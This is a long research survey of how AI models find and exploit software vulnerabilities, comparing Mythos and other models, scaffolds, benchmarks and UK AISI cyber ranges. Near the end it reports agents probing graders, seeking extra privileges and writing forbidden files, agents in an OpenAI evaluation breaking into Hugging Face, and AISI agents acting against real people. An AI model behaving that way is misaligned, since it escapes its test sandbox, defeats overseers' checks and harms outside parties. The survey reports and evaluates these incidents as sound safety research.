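The November dashboard again shows 88.0% exact agreement, now on 1,868 findings from all Claude models. It counts only findings on the ledger, meaning those Anthropic had reported or planned to report, which would exclude most false alarms and probably many minor bugs. Even in this group, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings and lowered 110 of the others to high. The ratings seem useful for deciding which reports to check first, but relying on them alone will overstate the number of critical flaws.

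By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. The confirmed bugs include some that someone had already reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is hard to reach. Anthropic lowered several of its totals that month after discovering many duplicates among the reported findings. It had still reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, although maintainers had patched only a minority of them.

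### What the successor models added

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had fixed in Firefox 148 with the help of Opus 4.6. The increase fits the results of Anthropic's controlled tests, but the search method may have changed along with the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, repeats the Firefox test on newer models. It also includes a smaller version of the OSS-Fuzz test, with about 830 entry points.

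| Model | Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | Full control of OSS-Fuzz targets |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2 | 0 (about 7,000 entry points) |
| Mythos Preview | 181 | 10 (about 7,000 entry points) |
| Opus 5 | 131 | 4 (about 830 entry points) |
| Mythos 5 | 221 | 13 (about 830 entry points) |
| Mythos 5.1 | 245 | 17 (about 830 entry points) |

The OSS-Fuzz results from April and September are not comparable. The smaller version uses only entry points known to have a crashing input, so a model has a much better chance of finding one. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts at the Firefox test, so that test can measure little further progress.

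On the smaller OSS-Fuzz test, all three newer models were about equally good at finding flaws, with some success on 79% to 80% of the targets. They differed in how well they could exploit the flaws. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on offensive security tasks. Opus 5 still wrote 131 Firefox exploits, compared with two from Opus 4.6 a few months earlier, which supports the view that much of this ability comes from general progress. The remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may result from that training decision, or Mythos 5 may be more capable overall.

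## Attempts to match Mythos with other models and built workflows

Anthropic's tests kept the scaffold the same and changed the model. Within two days of the April announcement, the security company AISLE argued that the scaffold mattered more. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, reported that small, cheap models could recover much of the same analysis. He concluded that the system around the model is what competitors would struggle to copy. AISLE sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The AI company Cohere bought AISLE in November 2026.

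The dispute that followed mixed up three abilities: recognising a flaw in code already picked out for the model, finding a flaw in a whole codebase, and turning a flaw into a working exploit. Fort treated these as separate tasks. But many people who cited him claimed far more than he had, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review of the dispute by a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems to test their security).

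### Recognising a flaw in selected code

AISLE showed eight models the functions that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws Anthropic had reported. Most of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. They had no tools and answered a single request for each function, which included some background on the code.

All eight models detected the FreeBSD buffer overflow, including GPT-OSS-20b, which runs on a single consumer graphics card. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b identified the whole chain of mistakes, and Kimi K2 identified part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, classified the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort calls this uneven pattern a "jagged frontier" and argues that no single model is best at security.

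The main objection was that AISLE had already done most of the search by choosing the function. One commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw. The OpenBSD prompt also told the models which kind of arithmetic to consider. Fort acknowledged that the results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve searching unaided, but replied that a well-designed scaffold would narrow down the code in much the same way.

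A useful model must also avoid flagging safe code. After a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability in the patched FreeBSD function, AISLE ran six models three times each on both versions. The models flagged the vulnerable code in all 18 runs, but also flagged the patched code in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b classified both versions correctly every time. A model that almost always reports a problem will flag vulnerable code too, so the perfect score on the FreeBSD flaw is weak evidence of understanding.

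Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much a model's success depends on which code it is given. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, asked five models to find the vulnerability in the whole file and then in the single function, with eight runs each. The table shows how often each of three leading commercial models produced a main finding that was largely correct. For OpenBSD, it counts runs that identified at least two of the flaw's three elements.

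| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Semgrep concluded that none of the models found the two flaws without extremely revealing hints. This conclusion fits the whole-file results, although Opus 4.6 reached the right FreeBSD function in seven runs after first reporting a different bug. It is too strong for the single-function results, where the models often identified most of the problem.

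The whole-file test resembles the start of a Mythos Preview run, in which Anthropic also assigned each agent one file. But Anthropic did not report how often Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw when given the right file, so Opus 4.6's eight failures do not show how far it trailed Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, the security company Vidoc got a different result with Opus 4.6, which reproduced the flaw in three out of three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

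### Finding a flaw in a whole codebase

AISLE answered the objection about search by building a simple scanner called nano-analyzer. Fort explains in *System Over Model* that it reads every file instead of choosing where to look. A cheap model first writes a briefing on what a file does and where untrusted data enters it. A second request uses the briefing to look for bugs, and its prompt includes worked examples of common memory errors. Further requests then challenge each finding. The scanner can search the code for text but never runs the program.

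AISLE first tried the scanner on the file containing the FreeBSD flaw. GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three runs, compared with two of eight when Semgrep gave it the same file and a plain request. The two companies graded answers differently, there were few runs, and AISLE knew what the scanner was supposed to find. This is still the most direct sign in the dispute that a scaffold can help a model find a flaw. AISLE did not report finding the OpenBSD flaw with the scanner.

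The company then ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. After ten hours, hundreds of findings had passed the scanner's own checks. AISLE's staff reviewed the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants and reported several real bugs. When Fort published the results, a FreeBSD maintainer had confirmed one bug, and the project's security team was investigating a memory flaw that was about 26 years old. Model use for all these experiments cost less than $100, excluding staff time.

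This shows that a weak model can find unknown bugs in a large codebase if something else separates them from the false alarms. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, who teaches a course on such pipelines, examined how hard that separation is. The test ran AISLE's scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the known flaw. With Gemma 4 31B, 30 findings passed the checks, but only one was a real defect, and it was not the known flaw. With GPT-OSS-20b, 21 findings passed, but the scanner had discarded the known flaw because the model gave inconsistent verdicts on it.

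In repeat tests, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further runs on the right file, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived 11 of 14 further rounds of checks. The earlier misses were therefore partly bad luck, but false alarms remained a problem. clearbluejar then added a stage in which the same model had to trace whether an attacker could reach each suspected bug. This cut Gemma's findings from 30 to five and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to four. When the researcher fed in the known flaw separately, the new stage kept it every time. The lists were then short enough to read, but a person still had to check them.

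### Provos's workflow

*Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* (Provos, 2026) describes vulnerability discovery as a problem of orchestration, meaning how a program divides up and directs the work. Niels Provos wanted his system to test suspected flaws by running code. He had himself added the code that caused the OpenBSD flaw, in November 1998.

His workflow has a fixed set of states, each with its own specialised agent. A coordinating agent chooses the next state by reading a journal of everything the others have tried. The coordinating agent never reads the target's source code. Each agent starts with an empty context window and gets what it needs from the journal and other saved files.

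The workflow also has three test environments, so an agent can test a suspected flaw on a single function, then on several components together, and finally on the complete system in a virtual machine. The simpler tests let it discard bad ideas with little effort, and the full-system test shows whether the flaw exists in practice.

Provos added these grades after his first test, on the old OpenBSD code. An early version of the workflow, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the flaw by reading the code but could not run OpenBSD and produced no proof of concept. He then stopped using the workflow and guided Opus 4.6 himself in Claude Code. The model reproduced the flaw in isolation and then crashed a real OpenBSD system in a virtual machine.

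This is weaker evidence than an independent discovery. Provos knew about the flaw and pointed the system at the code containing it, and a person guided the part that proved the flaw was real. The experiment shows that publicly available models could recognise and confirm the flaw, but not that they would have found it in a search of the whole operating system.

Provos reports that after he improved the prompts and the journal, the workflow ran its next investigations without steering and found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. In a media framework, Opus 4.6 found a flaw and confirmed it in a test of several components, though Provos had to help with the final test on the complete program. In another library, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw and produced a proof of concept without help. Provos later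 guided the stronger Opus 4.7 in working out how serious the flaw was. He withheld the projects' names while their maintainers prepared fixes, so outsiders could not yet check these results.

An investigation of a medium-sized codebase cost about $30 with Sonnet 4.6 and $150 with Opus 4.6. GLM 5.1 used nearly three times as much text, but its total cost was close to Sonnet's. Provos does not give a success rate, so the cost per vulnerability is unknown.

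The GLM result is good evidence that finding serious flaws does not require Mythos. It does not show how much the workflow contributed, because Provos did not test the same model on the same library with only a shell. He also did not compare GLM 5.1 with Opus 4.6 on the same target. The article's title is too broad, since a smaller version of Qwen 3.5 could not run the workflow. Provos himself concludes that orchestration requires a minimum model quality, which ordinary models now meet.

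### What different tools found in curl

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, could compare several tools on that program, which runs on billions of devices. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code for him. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team judged that one was a real vulnerability of low severity, three were false alarms, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with very few mistakes.

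AISLE's system, a tool called Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including perhaps a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than these tools and called the excitement about it "primarily marketing". He also thought all modern AI models were now good at finding security flaws. In a comment later that month, quoted by ndurner (2026), he said that none of the many new vulnerability reports had used Mythos and called the focus on it a distraction.

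Stenberg acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find. The agents in the Mythos scan also checked their suspicions by rereading the source, whereas Anthropic's agents could run the program. And curl is smaller than a browser and offers attackers fewer ways in. Mythos Preview contributed to many more fixes in Firefox than in curl.

The bugs that Mythos missed are harder to dismiss. AISLE received credit for six of the 18 vulnerabilities fixed in curl's next release. A critic suggested that AISLE had been scanning curl for longer, but Fort replied that it had found these six after the Mythos scan, in the corrected code. In August, after Stenberg wrote that neither Mythos nor Codex Security could find anything more, AISLE sent 29 reports, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). Curl's security team confirmed six of them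 as vulnerabilities within days, all of low severity.

These results show that a Mythos scan could miss real flaws that another system found. The reason is unclear because AISLE has not published its full system and its staff may have contributed a good deal. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from autumn 2026, Stenberg credits AISLE with 35 curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person. But he says that several engineers spent a lot of time on the work and that skilled people backed up the findings.

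The number of vulnerabilities found also does not show how serious they are. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's OSS-Scanner service to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which could under rare conditions let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. In November, the service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, but the maintainers confirmed only five, all of low severity. Stenberg did not know which model the service used.

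### Turning a flaw into an exploit

None of these attempts matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. AISLE prompted its models to explain how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, after listing which of the system's defences were missing. The answers were sensible, and several included ways around a limit on the size of the attack. None included the method Mythos Preview had used, and AISLE did not build or test any of the ideas. Fort thought this kind of inventive step might be where Mythos was ahead, though he expected the gap to narrow if the other models had tools.

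Provos's workflow only finds vulnerabilities. When he separately tried to establish the severity of the flaw GLM 5.1 had found, the model he was using declined to complete an exploit, and he settled for partial evidence.

Cloudflare provides more direct evidence because it ran Mythos Preview and other leading models in the same harness, so the scaffold cannot explain the difference in their results. In the passages quoted by ndurner, the other models found some of the same bugs and explained why they mattered, but stopped before combining them into an attack. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious exploit. The quoted passages don't include success rates, so they don't show how large the gap was. Heelan's QuickJS experiment had already shown that older models could write some exploits too.

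In June, Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* claimed only that AISLE matched Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. Fort argued that defenders rarely need exploits, because every fix leaves attackers with fewer flaws to exploit. Provos partly disagrees. He considers a working demonstration essential for defenders, because reading code alone produces too many false alarms for security teams to check.

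## CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym: how the ability is scored

Much of the dispute over Mythos arose because people compared results from different tasks. A benchmark avoids this by giving every model the same tasks and the same check for success. Three benchmarks are built from real flaws that have already been patched. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can trigger a flaw after reading a description of it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far an agent gets towards an exploit, while *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues) counts only complete exploits. The main test in all three starts from a known flaw, so none of them measures an open search like the one Anthropic ran on OpenBSD.

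| | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 1,507 in 188 projects | 41 in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | 898 in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel |
| What the agent receives | Source code and a description of the flaw | Source code, a description and the patch | Source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw |
| Success | The input crashes the old version but not the fixed one | Automatic tests of 16 separate abilities | The agent retrieves a protected string by exploiting the given flaw |
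| Budget | About 100 steps and $2 | 300 turns, best of three runs | Two hours, one attempt |

### CyberGym: triggering a known flaw

Wang, Shi and colleagues took the flaws from OSS-Fuzz and chose memory errors in C and C++ programs, which a detector can confirm automatically. The agent receives a description that usually gives the flaw's type, cause and approximate location. It writes an input, sends it to a server that runs the vulnerable program, reads the result and tries again. Large programs usually contain other bugs, so the server also has the patched version. An input that triggered one of those other bugs would probably crash both versions.

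CyberGym has four levels. At level 0, the agent gets only the code and can look for any flaw. Level 1, the standard task, adds a description of the flaw. Level 2 adds a list of the functions that were running when the program crashed, and level 3 adds the patch and the fixed code. Companies mostly publish level 1 scores, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst.

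The description makes the task much easier. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested small Qwen models, each able to run on a single graphics card, on ten CyberGym tasks. Each model attempted every task three times. The best model succeeded in 21 of 30 runs and the smallest in 14. In almost every run the researchers examined, including the failures, the agent named the faulty function and explained the flaw correctly. The failed runs went wrong later, when the agent had to construct an input that reached that function. Level 1 scores therefore mostly measure how well an agent builds inputs.

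When CyberGym came out in June 2025, the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9%. GPT-5 solved 7.7% when it acted immediately and 22.0% when it could reason first. In April 2026, Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, and several companies have since claimed more than 90%.

Scores this high no longer distinguish systems well. depthfirst found that some of the remaining failures came from problems in the benchmark, such as descriptions that did not match the patch. The company therefore suspects that a rise from 90% to 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than better security work. Part of the CyberGym team has built a harder successor, CyberGym-E2E, with 920 tasks in 139 projects, in which the agent has to find the flaw, prove it and write a patch.

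### ExploitBench: how far an agent gets

Reaching faulty code is much easier than taking over a program, but a pass-or-fail test gives the same score to an agent that stops halfway and one that never starts. Lee and Brumley therefore divide exploitation into 16 abilities in five groups. The agent first has to reach the faulty code, then trigger the flaw, then gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a region designed to contain the damage from such flaws. It then has to access memory outside the sandbox and finally run code of its own choosing. All of V8's normal defences stay on.

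Ordinary programs grade each ability, so no model has to judge whether an exploit works. The programs use new random values each time, and a submission has to pass three rounds. Each run lasts up to 300 turns, and a turn is one round of thinking and one tool call.

Lee and Brumley also tested whether coaching helped. In the coached runs, a program prompted the agent to submit its work after 50 turns without a submission, and to continue if it stopped early. After three quarters of the turns, it prompted the agent to concentrate on the most advanced result still within reach. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage in at least one of three runs.

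| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Access outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| Mythos Preview, coached | 38 | 37 | 27 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, coached | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coached | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
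| Opus 4.7, coached | 27 | 12 | 1 | 0 |

With coaching, Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox on six more flaws but completed two fewer exploits. The drop of two could easily be chance, though the advice to focus on achievable results may also have discouraged the agent from attempting the last and hardest step. Coaching raised the average cost of a run from about $204 to $299, so it was poor value for this model.

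With general reminders, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on nine more flaws, while Gemini's results fell by half. Connection failures explain part of Gemini's drop, since they ended about three times as many of its coached runs early. The reminders seem to help some models keep working, but they did not enable any model to finish an exploit. They contained no security knowledge, unlike the documents that Fang and colleagues gave their specialist agents, so the experiment does not show whether expert guidance would help.

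Lee and Brumley also ran GPT-5.5 inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-5.5 completed one exploit there, compared with none in the plain set-up, and the average cost per run fell from $51 to $10. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview had a larger effect on the number of exploits, adding 18 without a commercial scaffold.

The turn limit did not seem to hold the weaker models back, because many of their runs stalled well before reaching it. Newer models have since overcome this difficulty. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor.

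### ExploitGym: finished exploits, with and without defences

ExploitGym covers far more software. Of its 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent is given an input that triggers the flaw and must turn it into an exploit that runs code with privileges the agent should not have. Only code with those privileges can read the flag, a protected string. A second AI agent reads the record of the run and judges whether the exploit used the given flaw.

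In the main experiment, Wang, Schiller and colleagues turned off the software's standard defences and used special access programmes that removed the AI companies' safety filters. Mythos Preview exploited the given flaw in 157 of the 898 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so in 120. The researchers then reran each model's successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Flags retrieved through any flaw | Flags retrieved through the given flaw | Still successful with defences on |
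|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits, more than 80% of GPT-5.5's and all of those by the four weakest models. They include long-established measures, such as placing a program's data at unpredictable addresses. Even so, one model with two hours per task produced 45 exploits that worked against standard defences, which is a considerable number.

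Which model ranked higher depended on the software. Mythos Preview led on ordinary programs and V8, but with the defences off, GPT-5.5 exploited 22 kernel flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 12. The sets of tasks they succeeded on also differed, with only 91 tasks in common.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). Mythos Preview's 157 successes give it a score of 17.5%. The two scores are comparable only if OpenAI used the same time limit and left the defences off.

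### The UK's simulated attacks

All three benchmarks test one flaw at a time, whereas an attack on a company usually involves many steps on several machines. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on such attacks using simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. The attacker starts with access to one part of a company's network and has to take over all of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

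AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial ones.

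AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives May results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones three times. Test results can therefore become outdated within weeks, even when the model's name stays the same. On AISI's hardest single puzzles, The Decoder reported 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error.

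Both ranges were easier to attack than many real networks. They had no defenders, the agents were not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had planted a chain of weaknesses for the attacker to follow. In a harder range called Zero Energy, AISI strengthened the network's security and did not plant such a chain.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical problem stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

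The models therefore found routes that the designers had not prepared. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. Irregular, another evaluator, reached a more limited conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a set of separate vulnerability research and exploitation tasks, but it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target.

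### Contamination

The flaws in CyberGym became public between 2017 and April 2025. The training data of later models may include the bug reports, the patches or even inputs that trigger the flaws. The success check cannot detect this, because a memorized input crashes the program just like one the agent worked out.

ExploitBench's random values prevent the simplest kind of copying. Memory addresses change between rounds, so an address copied from a published exploit would fail. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with fixed addresses that the agents had guessed or learned from an earlier run of the program, and none earned credit, for the same reason. But a model can still remember the method behind an exploit, as a human expert would, and Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled out memorisation. ExploitGym has some protection against it because many of its flaws have no published complete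 exploit, and its AI judge rejects copies of known exploits.

Some evaluators keep their tasks secret instead. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports results on 100 private tests in which the agent examines web applications without seeing their source code. By 25 November, the best model, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22. BB Arena's tests are a different kind of task from those in public benchmarks and may be harder, so this result does not prove that contamination inflates public scores. Outsiders cannot easily check secret tests, and BB Arena has a commercial interest because it sells similar exercises for training AI models.

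### Which successes count

CyberGym gives no credit to an agent that triggers the wrong flaw, even if the discovery is valuable. Wang, Shi and colleagues reviewed these attempts and found inputs that still crashed the patched programs. These inputs revealed 17 incomplete patches and ten previously unknown vulnerabilities.

The same rule has a large effect in ExploitGym. Mythos Preview retrieved 69 flags through a flaw other than the given one, and GPT-5.5 retrieved 90. If every flag counted, Mythos Preview's lead would shrink from 37 tasks to 16. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. Less often, it decided that the given flaw was unusable and searched the program for another.

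The strict count helps a maintainer judge whether a particular flaw is dangerous. The total number of flags is a better measure of the threat, because an attacker would not care which flaw worked.

The strict count also depends on the AI judge. Human experts labelled 58 successful runs, and a judge built on GPT-5.5 matched all their labels. A judge built on Opus 4.6 matched 56 and wrongly gave credit in the other two cases. Wang, Schiller and colleagues used both judges for most models, but only the Opus judge for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, whose tests Anthropic helped to run. The 157 successes may therefore include a few that human experts would reject.

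Nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws can be exploited, and some of the crashes may be useless to an attacker. All of the models together, including runs with extra time, exploited 239, so a model that scores 17.5% may have exploited a much larger share of the flaws that can be exploited.

### Budgets and repeated attempts

An agent's score depends on how long it is allowed to work. In another experiment, Wang, Schiller and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours per task. It had 127 successes after two hours and 204 after six, and was still making progress. Opus 4.6 had 15 successes after two hours and only one more by the end, so a short test misses much of the difference between the two models. In the main experiment, Mythos Preview had 157 successes in two hours, 30 more than at the same point in the longer one, so scores from a single attempt can apparently vary by dozens of tasks.

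A time limit also penalises models that run on slow computers or busy servers. García-Carrasco and colleagues doubled CyberGym's usual one-hour limit because it cut off the slower models too often. Lee and Brumley limited the number of turns for the same reason, noting that some models got about eight times as many turns as others under ExploitGym's two-hour limit. Limiting turns introduces a different bias, since one model may think much longer than another in a single turn.

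In one set of tests, AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare new models with old ones. From these tests, it estimates the length of the longest task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Without the token limit, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a length. On its ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects performance to keep improving with more.

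Mythos Preview's results on V8 show how much test conditions affect scores. With V8's defences on, it exploited 18 of 41 flaws (44%) in ExploitBench but only 17 of 185 (9%) in ExploitGym. In ExploitBench, it could read the patch and had three attempts at each flaw. In ExploitGym, it received a triggering input instead of the patch and had only one two-hour attempt. Many of ExploitGym's V8 flaws also came from fuzzers, which often find bugs of little use to an attacker. Neither percentage measures the model's general ability to exploit V8.

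### Weak elicitation and the scaffold's share

An agent can also fail by giving up or refusing the task. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.7 exploited seven of the given flaws, fewer than half as many as the older Opus 4.6. The records show that Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding that the flaw was unexploitable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks for safety reasons, and GLM 5.1 refused 23. Better prompts might have prevented some of these failures, but ExploitGym gave nearly all the models the same instructions and no special tools for writing exploits. Mythos Preview received an additional file of instructions.

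The safety filters have an even larger effect. When the team turned OpenAI's normal filters back on and used the standard prompt, the filters blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5, usually before the agent had used any tools. GPT-5.5 achieved its 120 successes without these safeguards, so they don't show what an ordinary customer could get from the model.

Benchmark scores measure a model and its scaffold together, though they are often listed under the model's name alone. depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* describes a system that solved about 53% of CyberGym, compared with at most about 28% in earlier results. The company credits the gain to a better working environment and agent design. Soon afterwards, Anthropic reported that a new model, Opus 4.5, scored 50%, almost matching the specially built system. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.5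 in Codex, so the gap between their scores also includes any difference between the two coding agents. AISI uses a simple scaffold for its token-limited tests and acknowledges that a stronger one would produce higher scores.

### Why evaluators moved to zero-days

When models approached full marks on known flaws, evaluators increasingly tested them on current software, as Anthropic had done with Firefox. Models cannot have memorised reports of flaws that nobody has reported yet, and evaluators can accept any genuine flaw instead of requiring a particular one.

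OpenAI's policy classes a model's cybersecurity risk as "Critical" if, among other possible grounds, the model can find zero-days in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A high score for triggering known bugs does not show that a model can do this.

Wang, Shi and colleagues had already tried such a search with CyberGym's level 0 set-up. Their agents examined 431 open-source projects and found 25 unknown vulnerabilities. This shows that the agents could make real discoveries, but the percentage of flaws they found can't be calculated because nobody knows how many they missed. Comparing models is also harder, because once maintainers have fixed a flaw and published the details, later models may have seen it in training.

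Realistic tests of hacking ability can themselves be dangerous. Even in ExploitBench's closed environment, an audit found 21 cases of agents trying to inspect the grading program, gain extra privileges or write files in forbidden locations, though none succeeded. In July 2026, however, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR described the break-in in an August 2026 report. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved how it isolates and monitors its systems.

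AISI reported an incident of its own in August. It had been comparing two ranges, using seven models and 122 runs in total. In a few runs, agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, so restricting that access makes the tests safer but less realistic. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each run.

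## Experiments that vary the scaffold and the model separately

To find out how much a model and its scaffold each contribute to a result, researchers have to change one while keeping the other fixed. Galea Curmi and Wilde tried this on real vulnerability discovery in October 2026.

They used DeepSec, an open-source scanner from the software company Vercel, to search a working product that they call Conduit. Conduit passes requests from applications to the companies that run language models. Its source code is public, so the models may have seen it in training, but nobody had published the flaws at the time of the scans.

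### One scanner and 24 configurations

DeepSec's pattern matching selected about 150 suspicious files in Conduit for the agents to investigate. In the last of DeepSec's three stages, each model re-examined its own findings. The agents could only read the code, so the experiment tests prompts and background information, but not debuggers, fuzzers or other tools that run the target.

In the first experiment, Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 configurations twice each, where a configuration is a model plus the agent program that operates it. The Claude models ran in Anthropic's agent software, the GPT models in Codex, and most of the others in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal loop with a shell. Because the agent program often changed along with the model, the results rank combinations of the two.

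Conduit had no list of correct answers, so the researchers built their own checks. They first grouped reports that described the same root cause, meaning a mistake that a single fix would remove. A model from a different family then compared each new finding with the source code. Finally, a proof of concept had to run successfully on an isolated copy of the program.

These checks show that the code misbehaves, but not that anyone could attack a real installation. A firewall or login system outside the source code might block the attack. Feedback from maintainers also showed that the models usually overstated severity.

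DeepSec's own re-examination stage, which came before these checks, discarded many real findings. In an audit of 12 configurations, 680 of the 1,232 reports that the models had explicitly rejected were correct. Many of these duplicated findings the model had kept elsewhere, so the net loss was about 10% of the confirmed findings. GPT-5.6 Sol lost less than 2% this way, while one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro lost about 23%.

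### What a single scan misses

Together, the 24 configurations found 265 security root causes, 91 of them critical or high in severity, and 511 ordinary bugs. The best configuration, built on the open-weight model GLM-5.3, found 127 of the security root causes in its first run and 115 in its second. Of these, 82 appeared in both runs, so the two runs together covered 127 + 115 − 82 = 160, or 60.4% of the 265.

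Other configurations also varied from run to run. An average run found between 68% and 91% of the flaws that the same configuration found in two runs combined. Of the 265 flaws, 38 were each found by only one of the models.

The total of 265 flaws also excludes another 65 flaws and bugs that Galea Curmi and Wilde later confirmed in Conduit. Some came from their other experiments, and the models had found others in these same runs but then rejected them. The 60.4% is a share of the flaws the models found between them, so the share of all the flaws in Conduit is probably lower.

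Well-known and expensive models did not stand out in the number of flaws they found. Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), found 96 flaws per run, while Claude Opus 5 found 76.5. Composer-2.5, a cheap model from the coding company Cursor, found 91.5 at about $0.22 per flaw, and GPT-5.5 found 86.5 at $1.25 per flaw. These costs do not include the work of confirming the findings.

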